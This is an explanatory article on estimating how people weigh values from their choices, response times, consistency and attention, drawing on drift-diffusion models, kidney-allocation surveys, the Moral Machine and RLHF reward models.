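# Inferring how people weigh values from response times, consistency and other behaviour, for use in AI decisions

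## What does it mean to measure how people weigh values?

Preference elicitation is the practice of asking people to choose between options and inferring from their choices what they care about. Market researchers and transport planners use it to learn how buyers and travellers trade money against time or quality. Other researchers have since applied the same methods to moral questions, often because they want an AI system to decide as the people it affects would want. A choice alone shows which option a person prefers, but not by how much or how firmly. To try to estimate both, some researchers also record how long people take to answer, whether they give the same answer when asked again, and where they look before they decide.

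Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who could use it. The transplant would add ten more years to the first patient's life than to the second's, but only the second has a dependent child. Whoever doesn't get the kidney may die waiting for another. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked survey participants to make choices much like this one. They described each invented patient by the years of life the transplant would add, number of dependent children, past drinking and past serious crimes.

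A person who picks the first patient has treated ten years of life as more important than a child's need for a parent. This choice reflects a value priority, which is how much one value counts against another when a person cannot satisfy both. The priority depends on the quantities, so the same person might well pick the parent if the difference were two years. Researchers therefore want an exchange rate, which they calculate by dividing one trade-off weight by another. Trade-off weights are the numbers that a fitted model assigns to features of the options, such as life years gained.

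Each weight is for a feature, and the researcher interprets which value it reflects. One participant may favour the parent out of concern for the child, another out of respect for people who carry responsibilities, and the fitted weight on "dependent child" could be the same for both.

### What people say and what their choices imply

An alternative is to ask people directly what should count. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used both methods, on separate groups of online participants. They asked 100 people to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Participants named age 80 times as something that ought to count and 10 times as something that ought not to. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for health that a patient can control,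 such as diet and drug use, 44 and 9 for other health problems, and 18 and 5 for dependents.

A second group of 289 people then each imagined having one kidney to allocate and chose between patients in all 28 pairings of eight fictional patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or a skin cancer in remission. Participants chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94.0% of the comparisons where that patient appeared, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%. They also preferred a light drinker with cancer to a heavy drinker without it, at either age, so drinking influenced their choices more than cancer did.

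The two surveys agree on health, since the first group had also named controllable health more often. But what people name depends on what comes to mind, and the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Freedman and colleagues suspect that many more people would have endorsed criminal record if the survey had asked about it directly. Choices, meanwhile, can only show how people weigh the features included in the design. The team kept the three most popular attributes and dropped dependents, so the 8,092 choices it collected don't show whether a child outweighs extra years of life. A list of attributes doesn't show this either, because someone can sincerely hold that life years and children both matter without having stated how many years offset one child.

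Stated priorities, then, are what people say should count, and revealed priorities are what their choices imply. (Economists usually draw the line elsewhere. They class answers to hypothetical choice surveys as stated preferences too, and keep "revealed" for choices with real consequences. No real patient gained or lost a kidney through any of these answers.)

### The standard choice model

Researchers usually turn choices into numbers using log odds. If a person has a 75% chance of choosing patient A over patient B, the odds are 3 to 1, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Log odds of zero mean an even chance, and negative log odds mean the person is more likely to choose B. The standard model multiplies the difference between the two patients on each feature by the weight on that feature, then adds the results to get the log odds.

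$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = w_{\text{life}}\,(\text{life}_A-\text{life}_B) + w_{\text{child}}\,(\text{children}_A-\text{children}_B) + \dots$$

The analyst searches for the weights under which the answers people actually gave are most probable.

For example, a person might give a weight of 0.10 to each life year and 0.5 to each dependent child (the figures are invented). One child then offsets 0.5 ÷ 0.10 = 5 years. Five years is the indifference point: if the first patient would gain exactly five years more than the parent, the person would choose either patient equally often. In the case above, the first patient gains ten more years and has one fewer child, so the log odds of choosing the first patient are 10 × 0.10 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The probability of that choice is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%.

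This is logistic regression, which for paired comparisons is also called the Bradley–Terry model. Bradley and Terry gave each option a positive score and set the chance of choosing A at A's score divided by the sum of both scores. The two versions are identical if each score is *e* raised to the option's weighted sum of features. According to *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026), Luce later derived the formula from axioms about choice, and McFadden showed that it also follows if each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance with a particular distribution, and the person picks the option with the higher total.

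The 62% can mean two different things. If it is estimated from one person's answers, as in Boerstler and colleagues' study, it means that person would pick the first patient about six times in ten. Freedman and colleagues pooled everybody's answers, and in pooled data 62% is the chance that a randomly drawn participant picks that patient. The pooled figure could come from participants who each waver, or from a group in which 62% always choose the first patient and 38% always choose the parent, with no one in any doubt.

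### What the weights cannot show

Suppose a second person has weights of 0.20 per year and 1.0 per child. The exchange rate is still five years to a child, but the predicted choices are more consistent.

| Extra life years for the first patient, against one child | Chance of choosing the first patient, weights 0.10 and 0.5 | Chance of choosing the first patient, weights 0.20 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
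| 0 | 38% | 27% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 73% |
| 20 | 82% | 95% |

The second person's fitted weights may be twice as large because they care twice as much about both things, or because they care exactly as much as the first person but answer with half the noise, perhaps being less tired or less swayed by things outside the model. A fitted weight is the underlying importance divided by the amount of noise, and choices determine only the result of that division. Li and Xu state formally that multiplying the weights and the noise by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The noise cancels in a ratio of two weights, so we can read the exchange rate directly from choices, but not the size of a weight. Boerstler and colleagues in effect accept this when they rescale each participant's weights to a common length before comparing them, which keeps the ratios and discards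 the overall size.

More elaborate statistics do not solve this problem. Many economists had used a family of models called mixed logit to separate differences in what people care about from differences in noise. They reasoned that a person with noisier choices should have smaller weights on everything, so they looked for people whose weights all shrink or grow together. But weights can also move together for other reasons. In one example from Hess and Train (2017), *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, buyers of efficient appliances who respond strongly to rebates also respond strongly to cheap financing. An estimated correlation does not separate these causes from noise, so Hess and Train conclude that the published claims to have isolated noise are wrong.

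Even the exchange rate depends on the assumption that the noise is about the same for every question. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) separates the difficulty of comparing two options from the difference in their value. In the standard model, only the difference in value affects how random the choices look. But two patients who differ on five features may be hard to compare even when one is clearly better by the person's own standards, and a hard comparison can produce a near-even split that looks like near-indifference. If questions about children are harder than questions about life years, the ratio of the two weights may also be wrong. Without some assumption about the shape of the noise, it is impossible to infer from noisy choices even which option a person prefers (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, *Time will tell*, 2021).

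All this assumes that a researcher has many answers. A single answer shows which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. Someone who picks the first patient may have had a 51% chance of doing so or a 99% chance. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) gives this limitation as one reason why learning from choices takes so many questions. Knowing the strength of a preference can help predict answers to comparisons nobody has asked about. In the simplest case, given by Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) in *ResponseRank*, a person strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, so they must prefer B to C, and nobody needs to ask them.

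Answers that follow a rule perfectly cause a different problem. If a participant always gives the kidney to whoever would gain more years, raising the weight on years always makes these answers more probable, so the best-fitting weight is infinite. Statisticians call this separation. Analysts can get a finite weight by penalizing large weights, but Li and Xu point out that its size then depends mainly on how strong a penalty the analyst chose. Weights are therefore hardest to interpret for the people with the firmest rules.

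### Signals that might fill the gap

Response time is the time between a question appearing and the person answering it. Any computer-based survey can log it, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) recommends it partly because recording it takes no effort from the participant. Using it to infer preferences rests on the idea that close choices take longer. The best-known formal version of this idea is the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries. On this view, a person who gives the kidney to the first patient in two seconds probably has a stronger preference than one who takes twenty. The faster person may also just read faster, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that individual speed and task complexity both make it harder to infer preferences from response times.

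Consistency can mean response stability or coherence. Boerstler and colleagues define response stability as the share of repetitions of a question on which a person gives their own most frequent answer, so someone who picks the same patient eight times in ten is 80% stable. With two options, stability cannot fall below 50%. Researchers hope that wavering indicates a weak preference, and some people do waver on kidney questions. Coherence is whether a person's answers to different questions could all come from one ranking of outcomes. If a person treats one child as worth five years of life, and five years of life as worth two years on the waiting list, then they should treat one child as worth two years on the waiting list. When answers do not fit together in this way, no single set of weights describes them exactly.

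Process measures record what a person does while reaching a decision, such as where they look, how they move the mouse and the order in which they open pieces of information. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) describes a set-up in which an eye tracker logs participants' attention as they compare options, alongside their mouse clicks and response times. A participant who looks for a long time at the line about the child may be giving the child great weight, or the line may be badly worded. Concluding from a signal that a particular mental process produced it is known as reverse inference, and it is only as reliable as the grounds for ruling out other processes that could have produced the same signal. This also applies to conclusions drawn from a quick answer.

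### Where elicited choices have shaped AI

The largest exercise of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues launched in 2016 to learn what the public expects of self-driving cars. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, each fatal to a different group of one to five characters, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, and whether they were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

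Awad and colleagues report these preferences as differences in probability, not as logistic weights. Averaged over the other features of the dilemmas, young characters had a 0.49 higher probability of being spared than old ones. This figure depends on the mix of dilemmas the site generated, so it is not an exchange rate such as "one child offsets five years". The site's visitors were also self-selected, and Awad and colleagues tell policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. German guidelines from 2017 prohibit any distinction by age in such crashes, so following the majority preference on age would break an official rule.

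Freedman and colleagues used their weights in a kidney exchange algorithm. Kidney exchanges serve patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them, and the algorithm looks for cycles of pairs who can swap donors. Their version first finds the largest possible number of transplants, regardless of who the patients are. It then picks, from the solutions that reach this number, the one whose patients have the highest total score in the choice survey. In simulations covering five years, both the ordinary and the adapted algorithm matched about 62% of pairs. The ordinary one treated all eight patient profiles alike, while the adapted one matched the highest-scoring profile nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring one. Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange.

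The top profile scored 1.00 and the next 0.24. Freedman and colleagues attribute this gap to how rarely anyone chose against the top profile, and do not take it to mean that saving the first patient is four times as important. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the matches hardly changed, so tie-breaking depended almost entirely on the ranking. Trading two patients of one kind against three of another would require scores that show how much more one patient matters than another, and Freedman and colleagues declined to use their scores for that.

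Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same choice model to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model writes two answers to a request, and a person called an annotator picks the better one. After many such comparisons, engineers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They fit it so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one annotators pick. The standard formula for this is Bradley–Terry, in which the log odds of preferring A to B equal A's score minus B's. Engineers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, and annotators need not look at these new answers.

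A kidney model has a weight per life year that anyone can read and dispute. A reward model is usually a large neural network without a separate weight for each value. If annotators put honesty ahead of politeness, that priority is somewhere in the network's parameters, and no one can work out the rate of exchange by dividing one weight by another. Magnitudes also matter more for a reward model than for breaking ties. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an AI system choosing between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. The right choice depends on how much worse the catastrophe is, which annotators don't record when they only mark one option as better. The reward model has to estimate that difference by generalising from other comparisons.

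## Why would a slow choice signal a weak preference?

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better than the other. Psychologists have found this in questions with a correct answer, such as which of two numbers is larger, and in questions of taste, such as which of two colours someone prefers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that the pattern looks odd to an economist, because it means people spend the most time on choices where they would lose least by picking the wrong option. The pattern probably arises because people don't know at the outset how far apart two options are and have to work it out, which takes longer when the options are close.

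### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model is a mathematical version of this explanation. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) points out that psychologists developed the model for tasks where an experimenter can measure the strength of the evidence, such as picking the brighter of two lights. Researchers who study preferences are trying to find out that strength.

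In the kidney question, patient A would gain more years of life and patient B has a child. The person first reads the two descriptions. A running tally of evidence then starts at zero, and each consideration that comes to mind moves it up if it favours A and down if it favours B. The average speed of this movement is the drift rate, *v*, which researchers assume is proportional to the difference in value between the options. It is positive if the person prefers A, negative if they prefer B, and zero if they are indifferent. The tally also moves randomly, because different thoughts come to mind on different occasions. The person settles on A if the tally reaches an upper boundary at +*a* first, or on B if it reaches a lower boundary at −*a* first, and then presses a key.

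Reading and pressing the key make up the non-decision time. The rest of the response time, while the tally is moving, is the decision time. After *t* units of decision time the tally stands at

$$X_t = v\,t + W_t$$

where *W* is noise with an average of zero and a variance of *t*. The boundary *a* represents caution. A person with a high boundary needs more evidence before answering, so they answer more slowly and more consistently.

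These assumptions give exact formulas for the chance of choosing A and for the average decision time:

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean decision time}=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The term tanh(*av*) equals the chance of choosing A minus the chance of choosing B. For an indifferent person (*v* = 0), the mean decision time is *a*², the longest it can be for a given boundary.

The first formula is the standard choice model again, with log odds of 2*av*. The second leads to a useful identity. Score each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. The tally always ends at +*a* or −*a*, so its average end point is *a* times the mean score. Because the noise averages out, the average end point is also the drift rate times the mean decision time. Setting the two equal gives

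$$\frac{\text{mean signed choice}}{\text{mean decision time}}=\frac{v}{a}$$

Several learning algorithms for AI models build on this identity. Here are some values for a boundary of 1.

| Drift rate | Chance of choosing A | Mean signed choice | Mean decision time | Signed choice ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 | 3 |

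From choices alone, a researcher can easily tell a drift rate of 0.5 from a drift rate of 2, but can barely tell 2 from 3. If the researcher asks the same question 50 times, a person with a drift rate of 2 has about a 40% chance of choosing A every time, and a person with a drift rate of 3 has about an 88% chance, so 50 identical answers could easily come from either. However, the mean decision time is almost a third shorter for the stronger preference, and 50 answers are usually enough to detect that difference.

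Response times therefore add the most information when preferences are strong. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, the information that a question yields through choices alone is proportional to the variance of the signed choice. With a boundary of 1, this variance falls as the preference strengthens, from 0.79 at a drift rate of 0.5 to 0.07 at 2 and 0.01 at 3. When preferences are weak, choices vary enough to be informative on their own, and the paper finds that response times add little.

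### What response times add to the weights

Response times can help explain why one person's fitted weights are twice another's, as with the two people who chose the first patient 62% and 73% of the time. The second person may have a stronger preference (a higher drift rate, *v*) or may just be more cautious (a higher boundary, *a*). Their choices alone can't show which, because the log odds depend only on *a* times *v*. If the first person has a boundary of 1 and a drift rate of 0.25, their mean decision time is 0.98. A second person with twice the drift rate would take 0.92 on average, while one with twice the boundary would take 3.70.

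This doesn't fully solve the problem of noise. If a person's drift rate, boundary and noise all double, their choices and response times stay the same. Analysts therefore fix the noise at 1, so any preference strength they report is relative to that person's own noise.

Response times can also help when people follow a rule perfectly, because their choices alone give infinite weights. Their mean signed choice is 1, so the identity gives a finite *v*/*a*, equal to 1 divided by their mean decision time. But someone who always favours the patient with more years to gain may only be comparing two numbers, in which case their decision time reflects how hard the numbers are to compare.

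Researchers must subtract the non-decision time before using the identity. If reading and pressing the key take 0.5 units of time and a researcher forgets to subtract them, the estimates for drift rates of 0.5 and 3 become 0.32 and 1.20, so a sixfold difference in preference strength looks less than fourfold. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* assumes that each person's non-decision time is known and the same for every question. That is reasonable for pictures, but *Preference Learning with Response Time* notes that in language tasks non-decision time may depend on the text. For example, a longer description of a patient takes longer to read, so without a correction the person choosing will seem to have a weaker preference.

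An analyst has to reverse the reasoning so far and infer a weak preference from a slow answer. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) prove in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* that this is valid if drift rates vary across questions in a bell curve centred on zero and the boundary doesn't rise too quickly over time. Under those conditions, the slower an answer is, the more likely it is that the drift rate was small. A single answer is still weak evidence. With a boundary of 1, decision times at a drift rate of 0.5 have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.74, so many answers that reflect a weak preference are quick.

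### What can be proved without the exact model

One can accept that close choices take longer without assuming a tally or this particular kind of noise. *Time Will Tell*, by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, shows what can still be inferred.

Suppose a person's valuations fluctuate. On six occasions in ten they favour B by a margin of 1, and on the other four they favour A by a margin of 3. They choose B 60% of the time, yet on average they value A more, by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues define the underlying preference as this average, so a person can prefer A while usually choosing B. They show that this can happen in an ordinary choice between gambles, using the example of someone whose appetite for risk varies and who chooses between a one-in-twenty chance of winning 20 and a certain payment of 1. This person takes the certain payment 60% of the time even though the gamble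 has the higher average utility.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then assume that a larger margin on a given occasion produces a faster answer. They don't assume anything about how much faster. Let *p* be the probability of choosing A, F_A(*t*) the share of A answers that the person gives by time *t*, and F_B(*t*) the same share for B answers. The theorem states that the person values A at least as highly as B, on average, if

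$$F_B(t)\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,F_A(t)\quad\text{for every } t$$

If the left side is strictly smaller at some time, the preference for A is strict.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* shows that the condition requires at least as many A answers as B answers within any given response time. Suppose someone chooses A 60 times in 100. If 20 of the answers given within two seconds are for A and 10 are for B, and A never falls behind at any other time, the condition holds. If 5 are for A and 15 are for B, it fails, and the analyst cannot conclude that the person prefers A.

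The proof works because an answer comes by time *t* only if the margin on that occasion was at least a certain size. The condition therefore means that, for any size of margin, margins at least that large favour A at least as often as they favour B, so the average margin cannot favour B. In the gambling example, the condition fails in both directions. The certain payment wins more often overall, but the largest margins all favour the gamble, and so the fastest answers do too. The analyst therefore draws no conclusion, whereas someone relying on choice frequencies would wrongly conclude that the average margin favours the certain payment.

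The condition is loose enough to hold in common models of choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from any model with symmetric noise, including the standard choice model, always meet it for the option the person prefers. Data from the unbiased drift-diffusion model do too. For the usual models, the condition still holds when random variation is added to the response times, as long as that variation is unrelated to the person's valuations.

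This theorem covers only which option is better. A second theorem compares preference strengths, but it requires symmetric noise. Suppose a person chooses patient C over A and C over B 75% of the time each, and nobody has asked them to choose between A and B. For each pair, the analyst finds the time by which the person had given the fastest third of their C answers. If that time is four seconds against A and two seconds against B, the person prefers C to B more strongly than C to A, so they prefer A to B.

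The fraction is a third because it equals (1 − *p*)/*p*, or 0.25 ÷ 0.75. If margins are symmetric around an average of *m*, margins above 2*m* are as common as margins below zero, which occur 25% of the time. The fastest third of the C answers are therefore those with margins above 2*m*, and the slowest time among them is the person's response time at a margin of 2*m*. Comparing mean or median response times would not generally give the right ranking, because the correct percentile depends on how often the person chooses each option.

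*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) generalizes these results. An analyst who knew exactly how long people take to answer at each margin could recover the full distribution of margins from response times. If the analyst knows only that larger margins produce faster answers, they can recover fewer properties of the distribution. The approach also works for a group in which each person answers once. If the condition is met for such a group, the group values A more on average, provided that naturally quick and slow people are spread evenly between those who favour A and those who favour B.

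### Leaning towards an answer before reading

The formulas above assume the tally starts halfway between the boundaries. But some people lean towards one answer before they have considered the case. In the notation of *CogFormer* (2026), the tally then starts at *z* times *a*, where *z* is between −1 and 1.

Suppose the boundary is 1, the tally starts at 0.5, halfway towards A, and the evidence slightly favours B, with a drift rate of −0.2. The person still chooses A 67% of the time, with a mean decision time of 0.79. The identity gives a drift rate of 0.34 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.43, which is wrong about both the direction and the strength of the preference. An analyst applying the condition in *Time Will Tell* would also wrongly conclude that the person prefers A, because the tally's starting point keeps A answers ahead at every moment.

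If people lean towards whichever patient appears on the left, researchers can fix this by randomizing the sides, but that does not help if people lean towards whoever has a child. Such a lean could be a habit or a settled moral view that the person doesn't need to reconsider each time. If it is a moral view, removing it would remove part of what the researcher wants to measure.

Researchers can estimate the starting point along with the model's other parameters, but the result is hard to interpret. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), which reviews models of decisions in traffic, warns that during estimation, a change in the starting point, drift rate, boundary or non-decision time can be offset by changes in the others. A model with an adjustable starting point may fit the data better even if people had no prior leaning.

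### Cautious people and careless people

Caution also varies between people. Suppose one person has a drift rate of 2 and a boundary of 2, and another has a drift rate of 0.5 and a boundary of 0.5. The first person's preference is four times as strong, but they take about four times as long to decide (1.00 against 0.24). Ranking them by speed would reverse their order. The identity doesn't rank them correctly either, since *v*/*a* is 1 for both.

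With many answers from each person, researchers can work out both *a* and *v*, in units of the person's noise, because the log odds give *a* times *v* and the identity gives *v* divided by *a*. Exchange rates are safer still if the person is equally cautious on every question, because the boundary then cancels when the researcher divides one weight by another.

Datasets with one answer per person are much harder to use. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes a way to estimate a group's average preference from such data, but it assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If boundaries differ, the method's estimate approaches the least cautious person's boundary, not the average. Small differences in caution cause little error. If caution varies with something researchers can observe, such as the type of task, they can group the data by it and estimate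 a separate boundary for each group.

### Deciding when to stop thinking

Even one person's boundary may change while they think. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki ask how long someone should think if they want to choose well but also to save time. If the person knows how much better one option is but not which one, the best boundary is constant. Usually they don't know the size of the difference. A tally that is still near zero after a long time then suggests that the options are about equally good, so further thought is probably not worth the time, and the best boundary eventually shrinks to zero. In the choice data that Fudenberg and colleagues analysed, an approximation to this shrinking boundary described more participants than a constant one did.

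The log odds of choosing the better option are twice the drift rate times the height of the boundary when the person answers. With a drift rate of 1, a person who answers while the boundary is at 1 picks the better option 88% of the time, but only 62% of the time if they answer after it has dropped to 0.25. When the boundary is constant, slow and fast answers to the same question are equally accurate.

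A shrinking boundary distorts estimates of preference strength. People with strong preferences tend to answer early, while the boundary is high, and those with weak preferences late, when it is low. An analyst who assumes a fixed boundary will underestimate how much stronger the strong preferences are. Inferences about which option a person prefers are more reliable, since Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their condition still identifies the better option when the boundary shrinks. However, a shrinking boundary also makes the less popular answer slower on average, and so does a tally that starts closer to the popular one. If B answers are rare and slow, the person may prefer A, or may only have leaned towards A from the start.

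The stakes of a decision also affect how long it takes. Fudenberg and colleagues compare a choice between two houses with a choice between two lunches, with the same difference in value in each. They expect people to spend longer on the houses, because house values vary more widely, so a buyer starts out more uncertain and has more to gain from thinking. Someone might take thirty seconds to choose between two kidney patients and three seconds to choose a sandwich. An analyst who put both questions into one model and treated slow answers as weak preferences would conclude that the person cared more about the sandwich than about which patient got the kidney. The theorem that compares preference strengths doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that a given margin of preference takes equally long on every question.

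People under time pressure decide sooner and make more mistakes, so a survey participant hurrying to finish can seem to have strong preferences.

A quick answer may also mean only that the question was easy. Benkert and colleagues recall an old example in which people choose between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. Almost everyone immediately takes the dollar, but their speed doesn't show that they care deeply about it. Choosing between Paris and Rome takes longer, though that choice may matter far more to them.

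## How well do response times recover preferences that can be checked?

Experiments can test whether these problems ruin the inference in practice, as long as researchers have another measure of what people prefer. They usually get one by asking each person dozens or hundreds of questions and estimating their preferences from the choices alone. They then check how closely an estimate from response times matches it. The choice-based estimate also contains error, but it is a reasonable standard when it is based on enough answers.

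Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, made this comparison with four data sets. In two experiments, with 61 and 39 people, participants chose between a sure amount and a coin-flip gamble that could lose them money. In the third, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum, up to $54, 7 to 200 days later. In the fourth, 30 people chose between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous stranger, one more equal and one better for themselves. Participants had three seconds to answer in the delay task, ten in the sharing task and as long as they liked for the gambles. The experimenters paid out some of each person's choices, picked at random.

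The preferences in these tasks work like the exchange rates between values. Loss aversion is the number of dollars a person must stand to win to make up for the risk of losing one dollar. Impatience is a number *k* such that a payment of *x* dollars in *D* days is worth *x*/(1 + *kD*) dollars today. The sharing task measures how much of their own money a person would give up to avoid having a dollar less than the stranger, and how much to avoid having a dollar more. On all four measures, people were slowest on average when a question was close to their own indifference point.

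### Ranking people who gave the same answer

The 61 people in the first gambling experiment all began by choosing whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50, or decline and get nothing. Someone with a loss aversion of 12 ÷ 7.5 = 1.6 would be indifferent. Forty-four people declined, which by itself shows only that their loss aversion was probably above 1.6. If hesitation indicates a weak preference, the slowest of the 44 should be the least loss-averse.

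Ranking these people by speed gave a rank correlation of 0.43 with the order based on all 30 of each person's choices (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation). This is better than guessing, but not accurate. If both measures roughly follow bell curves, speed puts about 65% of pairs of people in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was about the same (0.41) among the 17 people who took the gamble, but in such a small group that could be chance.

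Konovalov and Krajbich also looked at questions that most people answered the same way, which can happen when a survey is badly designed or people feel pressure to answer in a certain way. They took the 4 to 10 questions in each task with the most agreement, kept only the people who had given the popular answer, and used each person's median response time. The correlations between these times and the choice-based estimates ranged from 0.50 to 0.84. The highest came from 20 people who had all chosen the selfish division. Those who took longer to choose it were more willing, on other questions, to give up money to avoid being ahead. These figures are imprecise because the groups had only 19 to 26 people. A correlation of 0.50 among 19 people is compatible with a true value from about 0.06 to 0.78.

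### Discarding the choices

These rankings still depend on knowing which option people picked. Konovalov and Krajbich then tried to estimate preferences without using the choices. A single response time isn't enough for this, because a quick answer could come from a very patient person or a very impatient one, but a second question can distinguish them. Suppose two people each take five seconds to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks, and the researcher then raises the later payment to $50. The person who was already going to wait speeds up because the choice is now easier, while the person who was going to take the $25 slows down because it is now harder.

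With many questions, a researcher can fit the drift-diffusion model to the response times alone and look for the preference that best explains which questions were slow. When Konovalov and Krajbich assumed that everyone had the same boundary and non-decision time, the estimates correlated with the choice-based ones at 0.36 to 0.57. When they fitted the boundary and non-decision time separately for each person, three of the four correlations rose, but the one for dislike of having less than the stranger fell to 0.09, so the method essentially failed to recover that preference. They suspect that there was too little data to estimate the model's four parameters, since each person had answered only 48 questions of this kind, with similar indifference points. The three better results are limited too, because they leave out people whose estimates reached the edge of the allowed range, including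 16 of the 39 people in the delay task.

### The slowest tenth

A simpler method did better overall. The researcher takes the slowest 10% of a person's answers and, for each question, calculates the preference that would have made the person indifferent, then averages the results.

Suppose three of someone's slowest answers in the delay task were choices between $25 now and a larger amount later: $40 in 30 days, $35 in 40 days and $50 in 60 days. A person is indifferent between the two options in the first choice if *k* is 0.0200, because 40 ÷ (1 + 30 × 0.0200) = 25. The same calculation gives 0.0100 for the second choice and 0.0167 for the third. The average is about 0.016, so this person should be indifferent between $25 now and about $37 in 30 days. The method ignores which option the person chose each time.

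The method uses only slow answers because fast ones are weak evidence of how strong a preference is. In the drift-diffusion model, random noise can quickly push the accumulated evidence to a boundary even when someone is indifferent, but a strong preference rarely produces a slow answer.

| Decision time | Share of answers, drift rate 0 | Share of answers, drift rate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 14% | 33% |
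| Over 2 | 11% | 0.3% |

The person with the strong preference is a little over twice as likely as the indifferent person to give a very quick answer, while the indifferent person is nearly 40 times as likely to give a very slow one. In this example, no answer is fast enough to favour the strong preference over indifference by more than about 3.8 to 1, but the odds in favour of indifference keep growing the longer an answer takes.

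These are the correlations between the estimates from times alone and the estimates from choices:

| Preference | Model with shared settings | Model fitted to each person | Slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Impatience | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Dislike of having less than the stranger | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Dislike of having more than the stranger | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

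As a check, Konovalov and Krajbich ran the same calculation on a random tenth of the answers, and the estimates were of no use.

The method pulls people with extreme preferences towards the middle. Its estimate is an average over questions the researcher chose, so it can't go above the average for the highest tenth of those questions or below the average for the lowest tenth. It also produces an estimate for everybody, even someone who follows a fixed rule. If someone always gives a kidney to whoever would gain the most years, none of the questions may be near their indifference point, and their slowest answers may only show where they lost concentration. Konovalov and Krajbich excluded several people with extreme estimates, including one who took the $25 every time, so we can learn little from their results about people who follow firm rules.

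### Slow answers and changes of mind

Response times also helped predict whether people would change their minds. In the delay task and the second gambling experiment, participants answered every question twice. Gambling choices that people later reversed had taken 2.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.4 seconds for choices they repeated. In the delay task, the times were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. The link remained after Konovalov and Krajbich controlled for how far apart the two options were in estimated value, so it is not explained only by close questions being slower to answer and easier to reverse. A slow answer therefore gives some information about that particular occasion beyond what the person's fitted preferences predict.

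### Do response times improve predictions of new choices?

For a researcher who already has the choices, the more practical comparison is between choices alone and choices plus times. *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times* (Clithero, 2018) made this comparison in two experiments, testing predictions of choices not used to fit the models. The drift-diffusion model, fitted to choices and times, predicted choices better than the standard logistic model in both experiments, and it also predicted how long the new choices would take. An earlier conference abstract, Clithero's *Using a neuroeconomic model of the decision process improves out-of-sample predictions*, adds that the gain was small when two items were very close or very far apart in value, and substantial in between. This makes sense because a choice between near-equals is almost random under any model, and any model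 can predict an easy choice.

Echenique and colleagues found a similar benefit in choices between earlier and later payments. They fitted a model to 100 of each person's choices and predicted another 40, with an average error rate of 6%. Adding response times made the predictions more accurate and changed the estimates of how people discount future money. Echenique and colleagues argue that the new estimates are more credible because they predict behaviour better.

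The largest reported gain comes from Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*. They applied the theorem from *Time Will Tell* that ranks two options by comparing each with a third. It correctly predicted 76% of new choices between gambles in one dataset and 72% in another, while the standard methods they tried reached at most 60% and 59%. Those methods were a weak comparison, since the paper cites work in which several established measures of risk preference predicted no better than assuming that everyone picks the gamble with the higher average payout. The response-time method also lost its advantage when they predicted how often people would choose each option, which requires a stronger assumption about the noise. The method also requires data from people who have made the same choice many times.

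A much larger test gives more reason for caution. In *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice*, Hellmann and Pachur (2026) combined 14 public datasets on gambles, with 1,388 people and 199,157 choices. The link between strong preferences and fast answers was considerably clearer in some datasets than in others. The drift-diffusion model described response times satisfactorily when both gambles had more than one possible prize, but rather poorly when people accepted or rejected a single offer or compared simple gambles like those Konovalov and Krajbich used.

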